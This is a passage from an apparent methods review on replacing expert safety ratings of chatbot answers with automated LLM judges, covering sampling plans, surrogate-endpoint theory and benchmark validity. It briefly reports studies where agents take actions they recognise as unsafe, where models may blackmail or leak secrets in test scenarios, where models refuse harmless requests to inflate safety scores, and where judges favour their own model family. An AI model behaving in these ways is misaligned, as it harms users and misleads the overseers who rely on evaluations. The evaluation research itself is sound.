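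The chances may also change during a study, as when a public leaderboard shows people more comparisons between models that are close in rank. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, show that ignoring the unequal chances can produce a wrong ranking even with unlimited data. They also prove that if the chance of comparing some pair of models shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can gain precision at the usual rate, even with help from a judge. The proof assumes that human preferences are somewhat unpredictable, as they always are in practice. In simulations that kept the chances above a minimum, using a judge let them avoid expensive comparisons and cut costs by up to 53%.

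### Rating only what the judge flags

If a company short of experts shows them only the answers that its judge has flagged, unflagged answers have no chance of being selected, so the experts won't see any harms that the judge missed.

Take the invented judge that flags 90% of dangerous answers and 5% of safe ones, and suppose that 200 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous. The judge flags 670 answers. Clinicians rate them all and find 180 dangerous ones, and the company reports a failure rate of 1.8%. The true rate is 2%, so the report is nearly right. But suppose instead that 600 answers are dangerous and the judge catches only 30% of them. If it also flags 490 safe answers, clinicians will again see 670 answers and find 180 dangerous ones. The company will again report 1.8%, when the true rate is 6%. More clinicians could not tell these two cases apart, because the difference lies entirely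 in answers that none of them reads. (A later section describes a real audit with this design.)

Rating a random sample of the unflagged answers solves the problem. In the second case, 4.5% of them are dangerous, so clinicians who rated 200 would find about nine. In the first case, only 0.2% are dangerous, and the clinicians would most likely find none. If they found none, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 140 of the unflagged answers were dangerous.

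Flags are still a good guide for allocating most labels. In the first case, the rule for unequal sampling would assign about 82 of 200 labels to the 670 flagged answers and 118 to the 9,330 others. An estimate from these labels is as precise as one from about 740 labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the previous section, using the same judge with 200 random labels gave an estimate only as precise as one from 257 random labels alone.

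A strict upper limit on the failure rate improves much less. If clinicians find nothing dangerous among 118 unflagged answers, the rest could still include as many as 230 dangerous ones. A company that has to prove that failures are rare must therefore pay experts to read many answers that look harmless.

### One rating each, or several

With money for 200 ratings, the company could have clinicians rate 200 answers once or 100 answers twice. If it wants an average, it should choose the first. For *M* ratings in total and *k* ratings per answer, the variance is

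(*k* × true variance that the judge misses + error variance) / *M*

Rating an answer a second time reduces only the clinicians' error, while rating a new answer also reduces the error from sampling answers. For the invented judge, with the variance of a single rating set to 1, the clinicians' error contributes 0.60 and the sampling of answers contributes 0.22. Rating 100 answers twice would therefore give a variance 27% higher than rating 200 answers once.

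*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same result for rankings based on human ratings. With the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

The answer changes when the study measures how closely a model matches human opinion on each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to examine when a comparison of two models against human ratings becomes statistically significant. When the models were compared by the average distance between their ratings and the human ones, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items. Even with 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 raters. When the models were compared by counting which one won on each item, adding items helped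 more.

These calculations also depend on whether the raters' errors are independent from one answer to the next. If one harsh clinician rates all 200 answers, adding more answers will not average out the harshness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits and found that studies need more raters than simpler models suggest. For the chatbot conversations in DICES, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. So the company should spread its 200 ratings over many clinicians, but have some answers rated twice to measure reliability.

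### When every output needs its own prediction

Wheat breeders have to choose between individual lines, unlike a company that wants an average. Ben-Sadoun and colleagues compared ways of spending three budgets on a baking test, which cost €150 per line, and a dough-strength test, which cost €20. The largest budget, €47,700, would pay for baking tests on all 318 training lines. Spending it instead on 264 baking tests and dough-strength tests for all 398 lines, including those to be predicted, raised predictive ability by 0.14. At every budget, the best plan was to measure dough strength on every line and spend the rest on baking tests. With this plan, the smallest budget, €16,760, gave predictions at least as good as the largest budget did with baking tests alone, at 65% lower cost.

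They also varied the price of the proxy. When a dough test cost half as much as a baking test, using it still raised predictive ability by 0.09 at the same budget, although the two traits had an observed correlation of only 0.45. For estimating an average, a proxy at half the price of the label would need a correlation above 0.94 to be worth buying. The proxy is worth more to a breeder because a line that skips the dough test has no measurement. A company that wants to find individual dangerous answers is in the same position, so it can justify paying much more for a good proxy than a company that only wants a failure rate.

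Lado, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Resource allocation optimization with multi-trait genomic prediction for bread wheat*, found a similar pattern in 495 wheat lines from Uruguay. The costly trait was dough strength, and the cheap one was the result of a sedimentation test, which measures how much the flour's proteins swell. Measuring dough strength on 99 lines and sedimentation on all 495 gave a predictive ability of 0.40, compared with 0.36 from measuring dough strength alone on 396 lines. Adding a second cheap trait raised predictive ability by a further 14% for dough strength, but by only 3% for another costly trait. As in the French trials, shared error may account for part of the gain.

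Choosing which lines to test mattered much less than choosing how many. Ben-Sadoun and colleagues' algorithm picked the lines expected to make predictions most reliable, but it raised predictive ability by an average of only 0.013 over a random choice. Nobody appears to have tried these plans for allocating tests on AI outputs.

Breeders accept whatever accuracy their budget buys. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, instead fix the accuracy and let the number of expert labels vary. The user chooses a tolerance, such as at most 5% wrong labels in the finished dataset, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The procedure has four steps:

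1. A model labels every item and states how uncertain it is about each.
2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible cut-off, the sample gives an upper limit on the share of the dataset that would be wrong if the model's labels below that uncertainty were kept. The procedure takes the lowest cut-off at which this limit exceeds the tolerance.
4. Experts label everything at or above the cut-off, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

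The guarantee holds even if the model's stated uncertainty is useless, but then experts have to label nearly everything. Candès and colleagues tried the method on three text-labelling tasks, using the older model GPT-4o and a tolerance of 5%.

| Task | Wrong labels if the model labels everything | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 25% | 28% |
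| Misinformation | 19% | 18% |

A simpler rule, in which experts label every item where the model's stated uncertainty is 10% or more, saved 63% on the global-warming task but left 10% of the labels wrong. On the political-bias task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Candès and colleagues raised this to about 42% by training a router, a small model that sends each article to whichever of the two language models is likely to label it with justified confidence.

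Even then, experts had to label 58% of the articles. At that rate, the invented pool would need 5,800 ratings, costing $116,000, so the method suits a company that needs a dependable label on every answer.

A 5% tolerance can also be too loose when failures are rare. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a judge that labels every answer safe has an error rate of only 2% and meets the tolerance. The method allows other definitions of error, so the company could count only dangerous answers labelled safe and limit them to, say, 0.2% of the pool. But to confirm a limit that low with a simple random sample, experts would have to label about 1,500 answers without finding any misses. The guarantee also assumes that expert labels are correct, but one clinician's rating is often wrong.

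### Choosing the answers that test a judge

All of these plans depend on how well the judge matches the experts, and measuring that takes expert labels too. *Metric Match* describes a way to use fewer. Several other language models first score every item, and the method calculates how closely the judge agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random sets, each with as many items as the experts can rate, and picks the set on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its overall agreement with them. Experts rate only that set, and their agreement with the judge on it serves as the estimate.

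The method assumes that if a set of items misrepresents how much the judge agrees with other models, it probably also misrepresents how much the judge agrees with people. The paper tested this on 15 sets of human ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts, using each of five language models in turn as the judge and choosing 5 to 50 items for the experts. On average, estimates from the chosen items were 18.7% closer to the truth than estimates from a random set, and reaching the same accuracy took 32.5% fewer ratings. In a medical example, 25 ratings gave the same accuracy as 50 from a random set, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per rating and $500 an hour.

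The advantage is an average over many trials. The chosen set beat a random one in only 53.8% of them, so a company that runs its test once may do no better than with a random set. The estimate can also be biased, because the method assumes that the judge disagrees with other models on much the same items as it disagrees with people. If the models all make the same mistake, such as overrating warm apologies, their agreement won't show whether the set contains enough of the answers affected by it. The company also can't safely reuse these labels to estimate its failure rate, because the method doesn't give each answer a known chance of selection. A random sample of 200 can serve both purposes, and at that size the company has less need for a specially chosen set.

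## What must hold before a proxy can replace an expert rating

Every plan so far uses the judge for assistance, meaning that experts still label some of the answers under evaluation and the judge's ratings help the company learn more from those labels. In replacement, the company compares the judge with its clinicians once and then uses only the judge to assess every later version of the chatbot, so the clinicians don't have to label new answers for each release.

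When the judge assists experts, they still rate a random sample of the new version's answers, which shows how the judge errs on that version. If the judge replaces them, the company has no such ratings and must assume that the judge errs on the new version as it did on the old one. A high correlation on the old version's answers doesn't support this assumption, because one model wrote them all. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug's effect on survival would take a decade to observe, and they have developed a theory of when a quicker measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, can replace the outcome that matters.

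### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard in 1989. As *Informed decision-making* reports, he required that a valid test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions. The treatment must affect the true endpoint, the treatment must affect the surrogate, and the true endpoint must depend on the surrogate. The fourth and most demanding condition is that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the true endpoint must not depend on which treatment they received.

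For safety labels, the model takes the place of the treatment, the judge score that of the surrogate, and the expert's verdict that of the true endpoint. The last condition becomes

P(expert calls the answer unsafe | judge score, model) = P(expert calls the answer unsafe | judge score)

At each judge score, clinicians must call the same share of answers unsafe for the new version as for the old, such as 30% at a score of 7. The company could then calculate the new version's failure rate without new labels, by replacing each answer's judge score with the share of the old version's answers at that score that clinicians had called unsafe.

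The Rogan-Gladen correction rests on a different assumption, that the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same across models. If a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and flags 5% of safe ones on every model, 67% of its flags are correct on a model that fails 10% of the time, but only 27% are correct on a model that fails 2% of the time. When failure rates differ between models, an imperfect judge can satisfy at most one of the two assumptions, so the company has to know which one holds, if either does.

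*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A marker can also meet the criterion for one treatment but not another, so a judge that met it for two existing models might still fail to meet it for the next one.

### How the order of two models can reverse

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of drugs against irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs suppressed the beats. A trial that began in 1987 tested whether suppressing them saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, it assigned 1,498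 heart attack survivors to flecainide, encainide or a placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the drugs suppressed the beats as intended, but by 1989 more patients had died on the drugs than on the placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs.

Two invented chatbots, A and B, show how a judge could mislead a company in the same way. Clinicians would call 10% of A's answers unsafe and 15% of B's. The judge catches 90% of A's unsafe answers but only half of B's, because of how they are worded. It also flags 5% of each chatbot's safe answers.

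| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 15% |
| Unsafe answers that the judge flags | 0.90 × 10% = 9% | 0.50 × 15% = 7.5% |
| Safe answers that the judge flags | 0.05 × 90% = 4.5% | 0.05 × 85% = 4.25% |
| All flagged answers | 13.5% | 11.75% |
| Failure rate, corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 7.9% |

The judge's count makes B look safer than A, although B is actually less safe. Correcting B's figure with the error rates measured on A gives (11.75 − 5)/(90 − 5) ≈ 7.9%, about half of B's true rate, and makes B's apparent advantage slightly larger.

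The company would not discover the problem through the usual checks. If it pooled equal numbers of answers from both models, the judge would be right on 91% of them, and its verdicts would correlate at 0.61 with the clinicians'. If clinicians reviewed only flagged answers, they would confirm 67% of A's flags and 64% of B's, so the judge would seem consistent. But among the answers the judge passed, 1.2% of A's and 8.5% of B's are unsafe, and this difference violates Prentice's criterion.

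Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias that results from applying one model's error rates to another. When the false-alarm rate is the same for both, it is

bias = true failure rate × (detection rate on this model − detection rate assumed) / (detection rate assumed − false-alarm rate)

For B, the bias is 15% × (0.50 − 0.90)/0.85, or about −7 percentage points. The models' order reverses if this bias is larger than the real gap between them. In the invented case, this happens when the judge catches fewer than about 62% of B's unsafe answers.

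Judges can be much worse at recognising success in long runs than in short ones. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the runs, but only 18 to 48% among the longest third. A judge could therefore treat every agent alike and still underrate one that takes longer to succeed.

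Estimating separate error rates for each kind of run helps, but it takes many labels. In a simulation with 48 kinds of run, a correction based on 4,800 labelled runs from elsewhere was still off by 7.7 percentage points on average. Having people label a random 12% of the evaluated agent's own runs reduced the error to about 2 points.

Error rates also depend on how the judge compares with the model it assesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family. This happens because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as right. The paper recommends measuring error rates for every pair of judge and model. In the reversed comparison that Fiedler found on biology questions, both judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better for one model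 than for the other.

### Correlation across patients and across trials

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains that medical statisticians now commonly test a surrogate at two levels. At the patient level, they ask whether patients with a better surrogate value do better later. At the trial level, they ask whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more, which requires data from several randomised trials.

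A breast cancer surrogate passed the first test but failed the second. The surrogate is a complete response, which means that the surgeon finds no invasive tumour left in a patient who was given drugs before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so it is a good guide to a patient's prospects. But a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events, so the response rate is almost no help in judging which treatment is better.

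The two levels can also agree. In eight trials of another kind of breast cancer treatment, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such a gap, and each has a plausible counterpart in safety rating:

- **Confounding.** Patients with mild disease do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever the treatment. Similarly, both clinicians and a judge may rate answers about self-harm as more dangerous than answers about sleep. Their ratings would then correlate even if the judge could not tell a good answer about self-harm from a bad one. When two chatbots reply to the same messages, the topics cancel out, and so does this part of the correlation.
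- **Direct effects.** A drug may shrink tumours but have a lethal side effect. A new version of a chatbot may sound more caring but get doses wrong, which the judge doesn't check.
- **Action on the surrogate.** Doctors often treat patients without a complete response more aggressively, which can even out survival. A company that rewrites every flagged answer before the user sees it weakens the link between flags and harm in the same way.

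In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the theory to AI products, treating each product change as a trial. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion and trial-level validity are independent. The criterion can hold exactly in every comparison between an old and a new version even when a better judge score does not predict whether the next change will help. This can happen if the relation between score and outcome is the same for both versions within each comparison but differs between comparisons.

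So 10,000 labelled answers from one pair of versions amount to a single trial. A company would need labels from many pairs to learn whether changes in the judge's scores predict changes in the expert labels. Schultzberg simulated a rule for releasing product changes based on judge scores alone, designed so that at most 5% of the released changes would fail to improve the product. With 100 past changes to learn from, the rule exceeded that limit in a fifth of the simulations, and with 400 it did so in 6%. Few companies will have expert labels for that many versions of one chatbot.

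The past changes also have to be of the same kind as the next one. In one of Schultzberg's examples, judge scores have no predictive value within either of two groups of changes. Pooling the groups still gives a squared correlation of 0.81, because one group is better on both measures.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments in which a website tested different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction for noise, differences in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. The rule sent every change to a live test. This was a hard case because informative headlines don't necessarily attract clicks.

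Even a good surrogate can become less predictive. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease worsened once explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. The figure was 46% in a later analysis, when more follow-up treatments were available. A company that had stopped collecting expert labels could not detect such a decline. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of the changes that the rule would have released.

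### What each use of a judge requires

How much must carry over to a new model depends on what the company wants from the judge:

| Use | What must hold for the new model |
|---|---|
| Finding unsafe outputs | The judge separates the model's safe and unsafe answers well |
| Ranking it against other models | The judge's bias differs between the models by less than their true failure rates do |
| Stating its failure rate | The judge's errors, after any correction, average out to zero |

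A proxy can succeed at one of these and fail at another. In *FindLink* (2026), a test of how well models assess links between scientific ideas, average scores from human reviewers and a judge correlated at 0.96 across 12 systems, but the reviewers gave one system 3.48 out of 5 and the judge gave it only 2.25.

A judge can also rank models fairly well while often disagreeing with people about individual answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared answers from nine systems, and their chance-corrected agreement with human votes was typically only 0.22. Two of the judges still ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did. Another ordered 15 pairs differently from people, so the ranking depended heavily on the choice of judge.

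High correlations between rankings are easier to get when the systems differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. A company deciding on a release usually compares two similar versions, so a high correlation across a mixed set of models is weak evidence that the judge can tell those versions apart.

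*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a way to check levels. The company uses one model's labels to learn how to convert judge scores into predicted expert labels. It then collects a small labelled sample from each new model and tests whether the predictions are right on average. This condition is weaker than Prentice's because errors in opposite directions may cancel out. It is enough for estimating an average, but predictions could pass the test and still be seriously wrong on one topic.

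The experiment used 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chat system. The conversion also worked for most of the new versions, but it failed for one that was deliberately unhelpful, predicting labels that were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests the procedure, not agreement with people.

This check requires new expert labels for every model, so the proxy would still be assisting the experts rather than replacing them, though the company may need fewer labels. For the invented model B, a random sample of 200 answers would contain about 30 unsafe ones, but the corrected judge predicts 16. That difference would usually be clear. In a sample of 50, the expected counts would be about 7.5 and 4, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

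### What safety benchmarks measure

Companies also use benchmark scores in place of expert review, and there the question is whether the score measures what experts mean by safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, examined eight safety benchmarks with 192 language models. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, so that

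P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The chance is one half when *θ* = *b*, and *a* determines how steeply it rises with *θ* around that point. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to ask how many underlying factors would account for the correlations among the eight abilities.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%:

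| Factor | Benchmarks | Relation to refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Correlation of 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Correlation of 0.65 |

OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores correlated at about −0.7 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore raise its average across the suite by refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. For the invented company, whose users are in crisis, such a model might be more dangerous despite its higher average.

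Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks correlate, and that their data do not clearly show whether there are two factors or three. The grouping also follows the scoring method, since language models graded all four benchmarks in the first factor and a search for fixed phrases graded both in the third. Part of the third factor may therefore be error that the two phrase searches share.

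Even one benchmark can measure several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench. Separate refusal abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better than any single ability. On a few prompts, models from different developers behaved differently despite having the same overall refusal ability, but most of these differences disappeared when the comparison used the narrower abilities. Three related datasets were not useful for comparing models because almost every model passed almost every prompt.

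### Benchmarks that track general capability

A safety benchmark may also mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 capability benchmarks, with the weights chosen to make the score vary as much as possible between models. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with this score. The correlations were 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, which both measure how well models satisfy human preferences, compared with an average of 0.68 among the capability benchmarks. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

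This is a problem for replacement because a new version is usually more capable than the last, so its score on such a benchmark will tend to rise even if experts would rate it no safer, or less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found preliminary signs on several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. On some of the benchmarks, some agents also recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, so a test of recognition cannot replace a test of behaviour.

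Later work suggests that the link with capability depends on the benchmark, the scoring rule and the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16.

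R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results.

Wang and colleagues also compared knowledge with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the original models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, and it is unclear from the data whether the relationship had really changed.

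Correlations across small sets of models are unreliable. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

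## How closely automated judges match expert safety ratings

Most studies of automated judges measure how often the judge agrees with people about ordinary outputs. They rarely test whether it could replace experts on a new model. Researchers usually call all of these people "human", although their knowledge of the subject varies widely. Experts have a qualification or years of work in the field. Trained annotators follow written instructions, sometimes from experts, but lack that background. Crowd workers are members of the public, recruited in large numbers so that individual quirks average out. A judge that agrees with a crowd may still disagree with an expert such as a psychiatrist.

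### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

When nearly all outputs are safe, two raters will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a dangerous one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and negative for anything worse.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge whether 250 responses gave useful help with a harmful request. The models agreed on 95.2% of the responses. But one flagged only 21 and the other 19, so they would have agreed on about 85.3% by chance. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.952 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.67. The counts imply that both models flagged 14 responses and only one model flagged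 each of 12 others, so they disagreed on nearly half of the responses that either flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. The invented judge that flags 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones would have a kappa of 0.85 against perfect labels if half the answers were unsafe, but only 0.40 if 2% were. Many studies add unsafe outputs to their test sets, so their kappas will be higher than the same judges would get on a chatbot's everyday answers.

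For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. Like reliability, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. The version for absolute agreement also counts consistent differences between raters as error:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining error)

Suppose one clinician always scores exactly 20 points higher than another. Their ordinary correlation is 1, but their intraclass correlation is 0.67 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

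### Mental health

A chatbot that goes along with whatever a user says could be especially harmful to someone with delusions or hallucinations. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can recognise bad responses to such users. Reese and colleagues had a language model rewrite patient descriptions from the clinical literature as messages to a chatbot. Four chatbots answered 16 of these messages, giving 64 responses. The researchers then wrote seven yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it validates the delusion, with advice from three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists.

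Two trained annotators each answered all seven questions about every response, 448 answers per person, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements. Against the settled labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, each averaged over 25 runs. The gap between Gemini's 0.75 and the annotators' 0.80 is larger than it looks, because Gemini was compared with the settled labels, which should contain less noise than one person's.

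The paper's title calls the method clinically validated, but clinicians helped only with the questions. Neither annotator had clinical training, so the results show that a judge can apply the questions much as two briefed non-clinicians do. Clinicians might have answered differently or objected to a question. Under one of the seven questions, challenging the user's delusion counts as a fault, yet guidelines that Reese and colleagues cite advise clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs.

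Agreement varied widely between questions. Gemini matched the labels perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help. But a majority vote of the three judges reached an agreement of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished the delusion, for instance by advising a user who saw hostile forces to build a protective barrier. A company that looked only at the overall figure would miss its judge's weakness on one of the more dangerous faults.

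The majority vote, which the paper calls a jury, had an overall kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The 0.01 difference between them is not meaningful with 64 responses. A plausible reason the jury didn't help is that a majority vote gives every judge the same weight, so the two weaker judges overrule the best one whenever they agree against it. An index would give the best judge more weight.

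Narrow questions seem to make agreement easier. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study that wrote a separate yes/no question for each prompt. Its two human raters reached 0.96 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that also works for more than two raters. In another study, which used a ten-point scale and broad criteria, judges and human raters hardly agreed. But writing a new question for every prompt takes up the expert time that a judge is supposed to save, so Reese and colleagues used the same seven questions for every prompt.

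In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians labelled the conversations. The automated judges also did well overall but missed many of the most harmful cases.

### Chemical and biological risk

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's numerical scores with those of experts. They tested 12 commercial models on dangerous chemistry and biology, using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, as the main judge. Three experts in chemical and biological safety then independently scored 50 conversations and 50 single answers, without seeing which model had written the text or how the judge had scored it.

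The conversations received a defence score. In each one, an automated attacker pressed the model for dangerous information over five rounds, and a high score means the model resisted. The single answers received a harm score, which applies only when the model complied. The harm score rises with how complete, practical and novel the dangerous content is, and with how easily someone could obtain what it requires. Both scores run from 0 to 100, but a higher number is better only for the defence score.

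| | Defence (higher is safer) | Harm (higher is more dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation among the experts | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts' mean | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Intraclass correlation between judge and experts' mean | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Experts' mean score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's mean score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Effect of the judge's error | Models look 23.8 points safer | Answers look 18.4 points more harmful |

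Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the items. The judge put them in roughly the experts' order but scored them far too high, which is why its intraclass correlations are much lower than its rank correlations. Noise in the expert labels can't explain much of the gap, because the experts agree so closely that the noise ceiling for the mean of three ratings is about 0.97 or higher.

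Errors of this size make any fixed safety limit unreliable. If a regulator required an average defence score of at least 70 and an average harm score of at most 50, these samples would meet the first requirement and fail the second by the judge's scores. The experts' scores would reverse both results.

Subtracting the average error would not correct the judge's scores, because the error was not constant. On defence, the judge scored an average of 17 points above the experts for the 31 conversations it called safe, 31 points above for the 11 it called borderline, and 40 points above for the eight it called unsafe. On harm, it came closest to the experts on the most harmful answers. On both measures, it inflated low scores the most. This pattern is worse for defence, because the low scores there belong to the models that gave way. Errors on individual conversations were larger still, and about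 95% of them should fall between 28 points below the experts' mean and 75 points above it.

Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, which is easier to justify for defence than for harm. The 12 models' average defence scores ranged from 60.2 to 99.6, and their ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from the average of five other judges. For harm, the average scores spanned only 8.6 points, and the correlation was 0.78.

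The harm ranking is also biased by different amounts for different models. GPT-4o mini scored answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other judges did on average, but scored other companies' answers only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. This difference of five or six points is large enough to reorder models that lie within 8.6 points of one another. If GPT-4o mini finds its own family's answers more complete and practical, that preference raises their harm scores.

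The expert scores are too few to rank the models, because 50 answers spread over 12 models is only about four each. They do show that the judge can rank individual conversations and answers fairly well. The evidence that it can rank models comes mostly from other judges, which may make the same mistakes.

### General conversation and ordinary harmful requests

*Annotation Alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an early comparison, tested GPT-4 on 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, each rated for safety by 112 lay raters. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the crowd's average, compared with 0.51 for the median rater's. Beating the median rater is a modest achievement, since one person's rating is noisy and a correlation of 0.59 leaves about 65% of the variance in the average unexplained. GPT-4 also failed to predict when one demographic group would find a conversation more unsafe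 than another did, so a company using it as a judge would approximate average opinion but miss these differences.

Some newer studies compare judges with a single person. To check their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhou and colleagues had one annotator label 185 responses to harmful requests without seeing the judge's verdicts. The kappa was 0.91 on whether the model had refused and 0.86 on whether it had given useful help with the harmful request. On the second question, agreement was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese, and 0.81 for requests mixing the two. These figures are high partly because the sample deliberately included many unsafe responses. The judge still did far better than a search for fixed phrases, which labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe, while the judge labelled roughly 10% unsafe.

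Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared 37 general language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, as judges. One annotator labelled 534 items across eight tasks, six of which involved undesirable content such as illegal advice or successful attacks on a model's safeguards. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters came close to the annotator's labels, but nearly all models with 8 billion parameters or fewer performed too poorly to advance to the full test.

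Three OpenAI reasoning models also dropped out, because their content filters blocked material that looked illegal or harmful and they couldn't grade it. If the invented company used such a judge, some of its 10,000 answers would have no score, and these would probably include many of the worst. Counting the unscored answers as safe would hide the bad ones, and excluding them would make the average too favourable.

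A judge that matches one annotator has reproduced one person's opinion. With only one label per item, nobody can tell whether a kappa of 0.86 is near the noise ceiling or well below it, or how well the judge would agree with another annotator. Experts can disagree, as the two clinicians in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* did about how often the same answers broke a rule.

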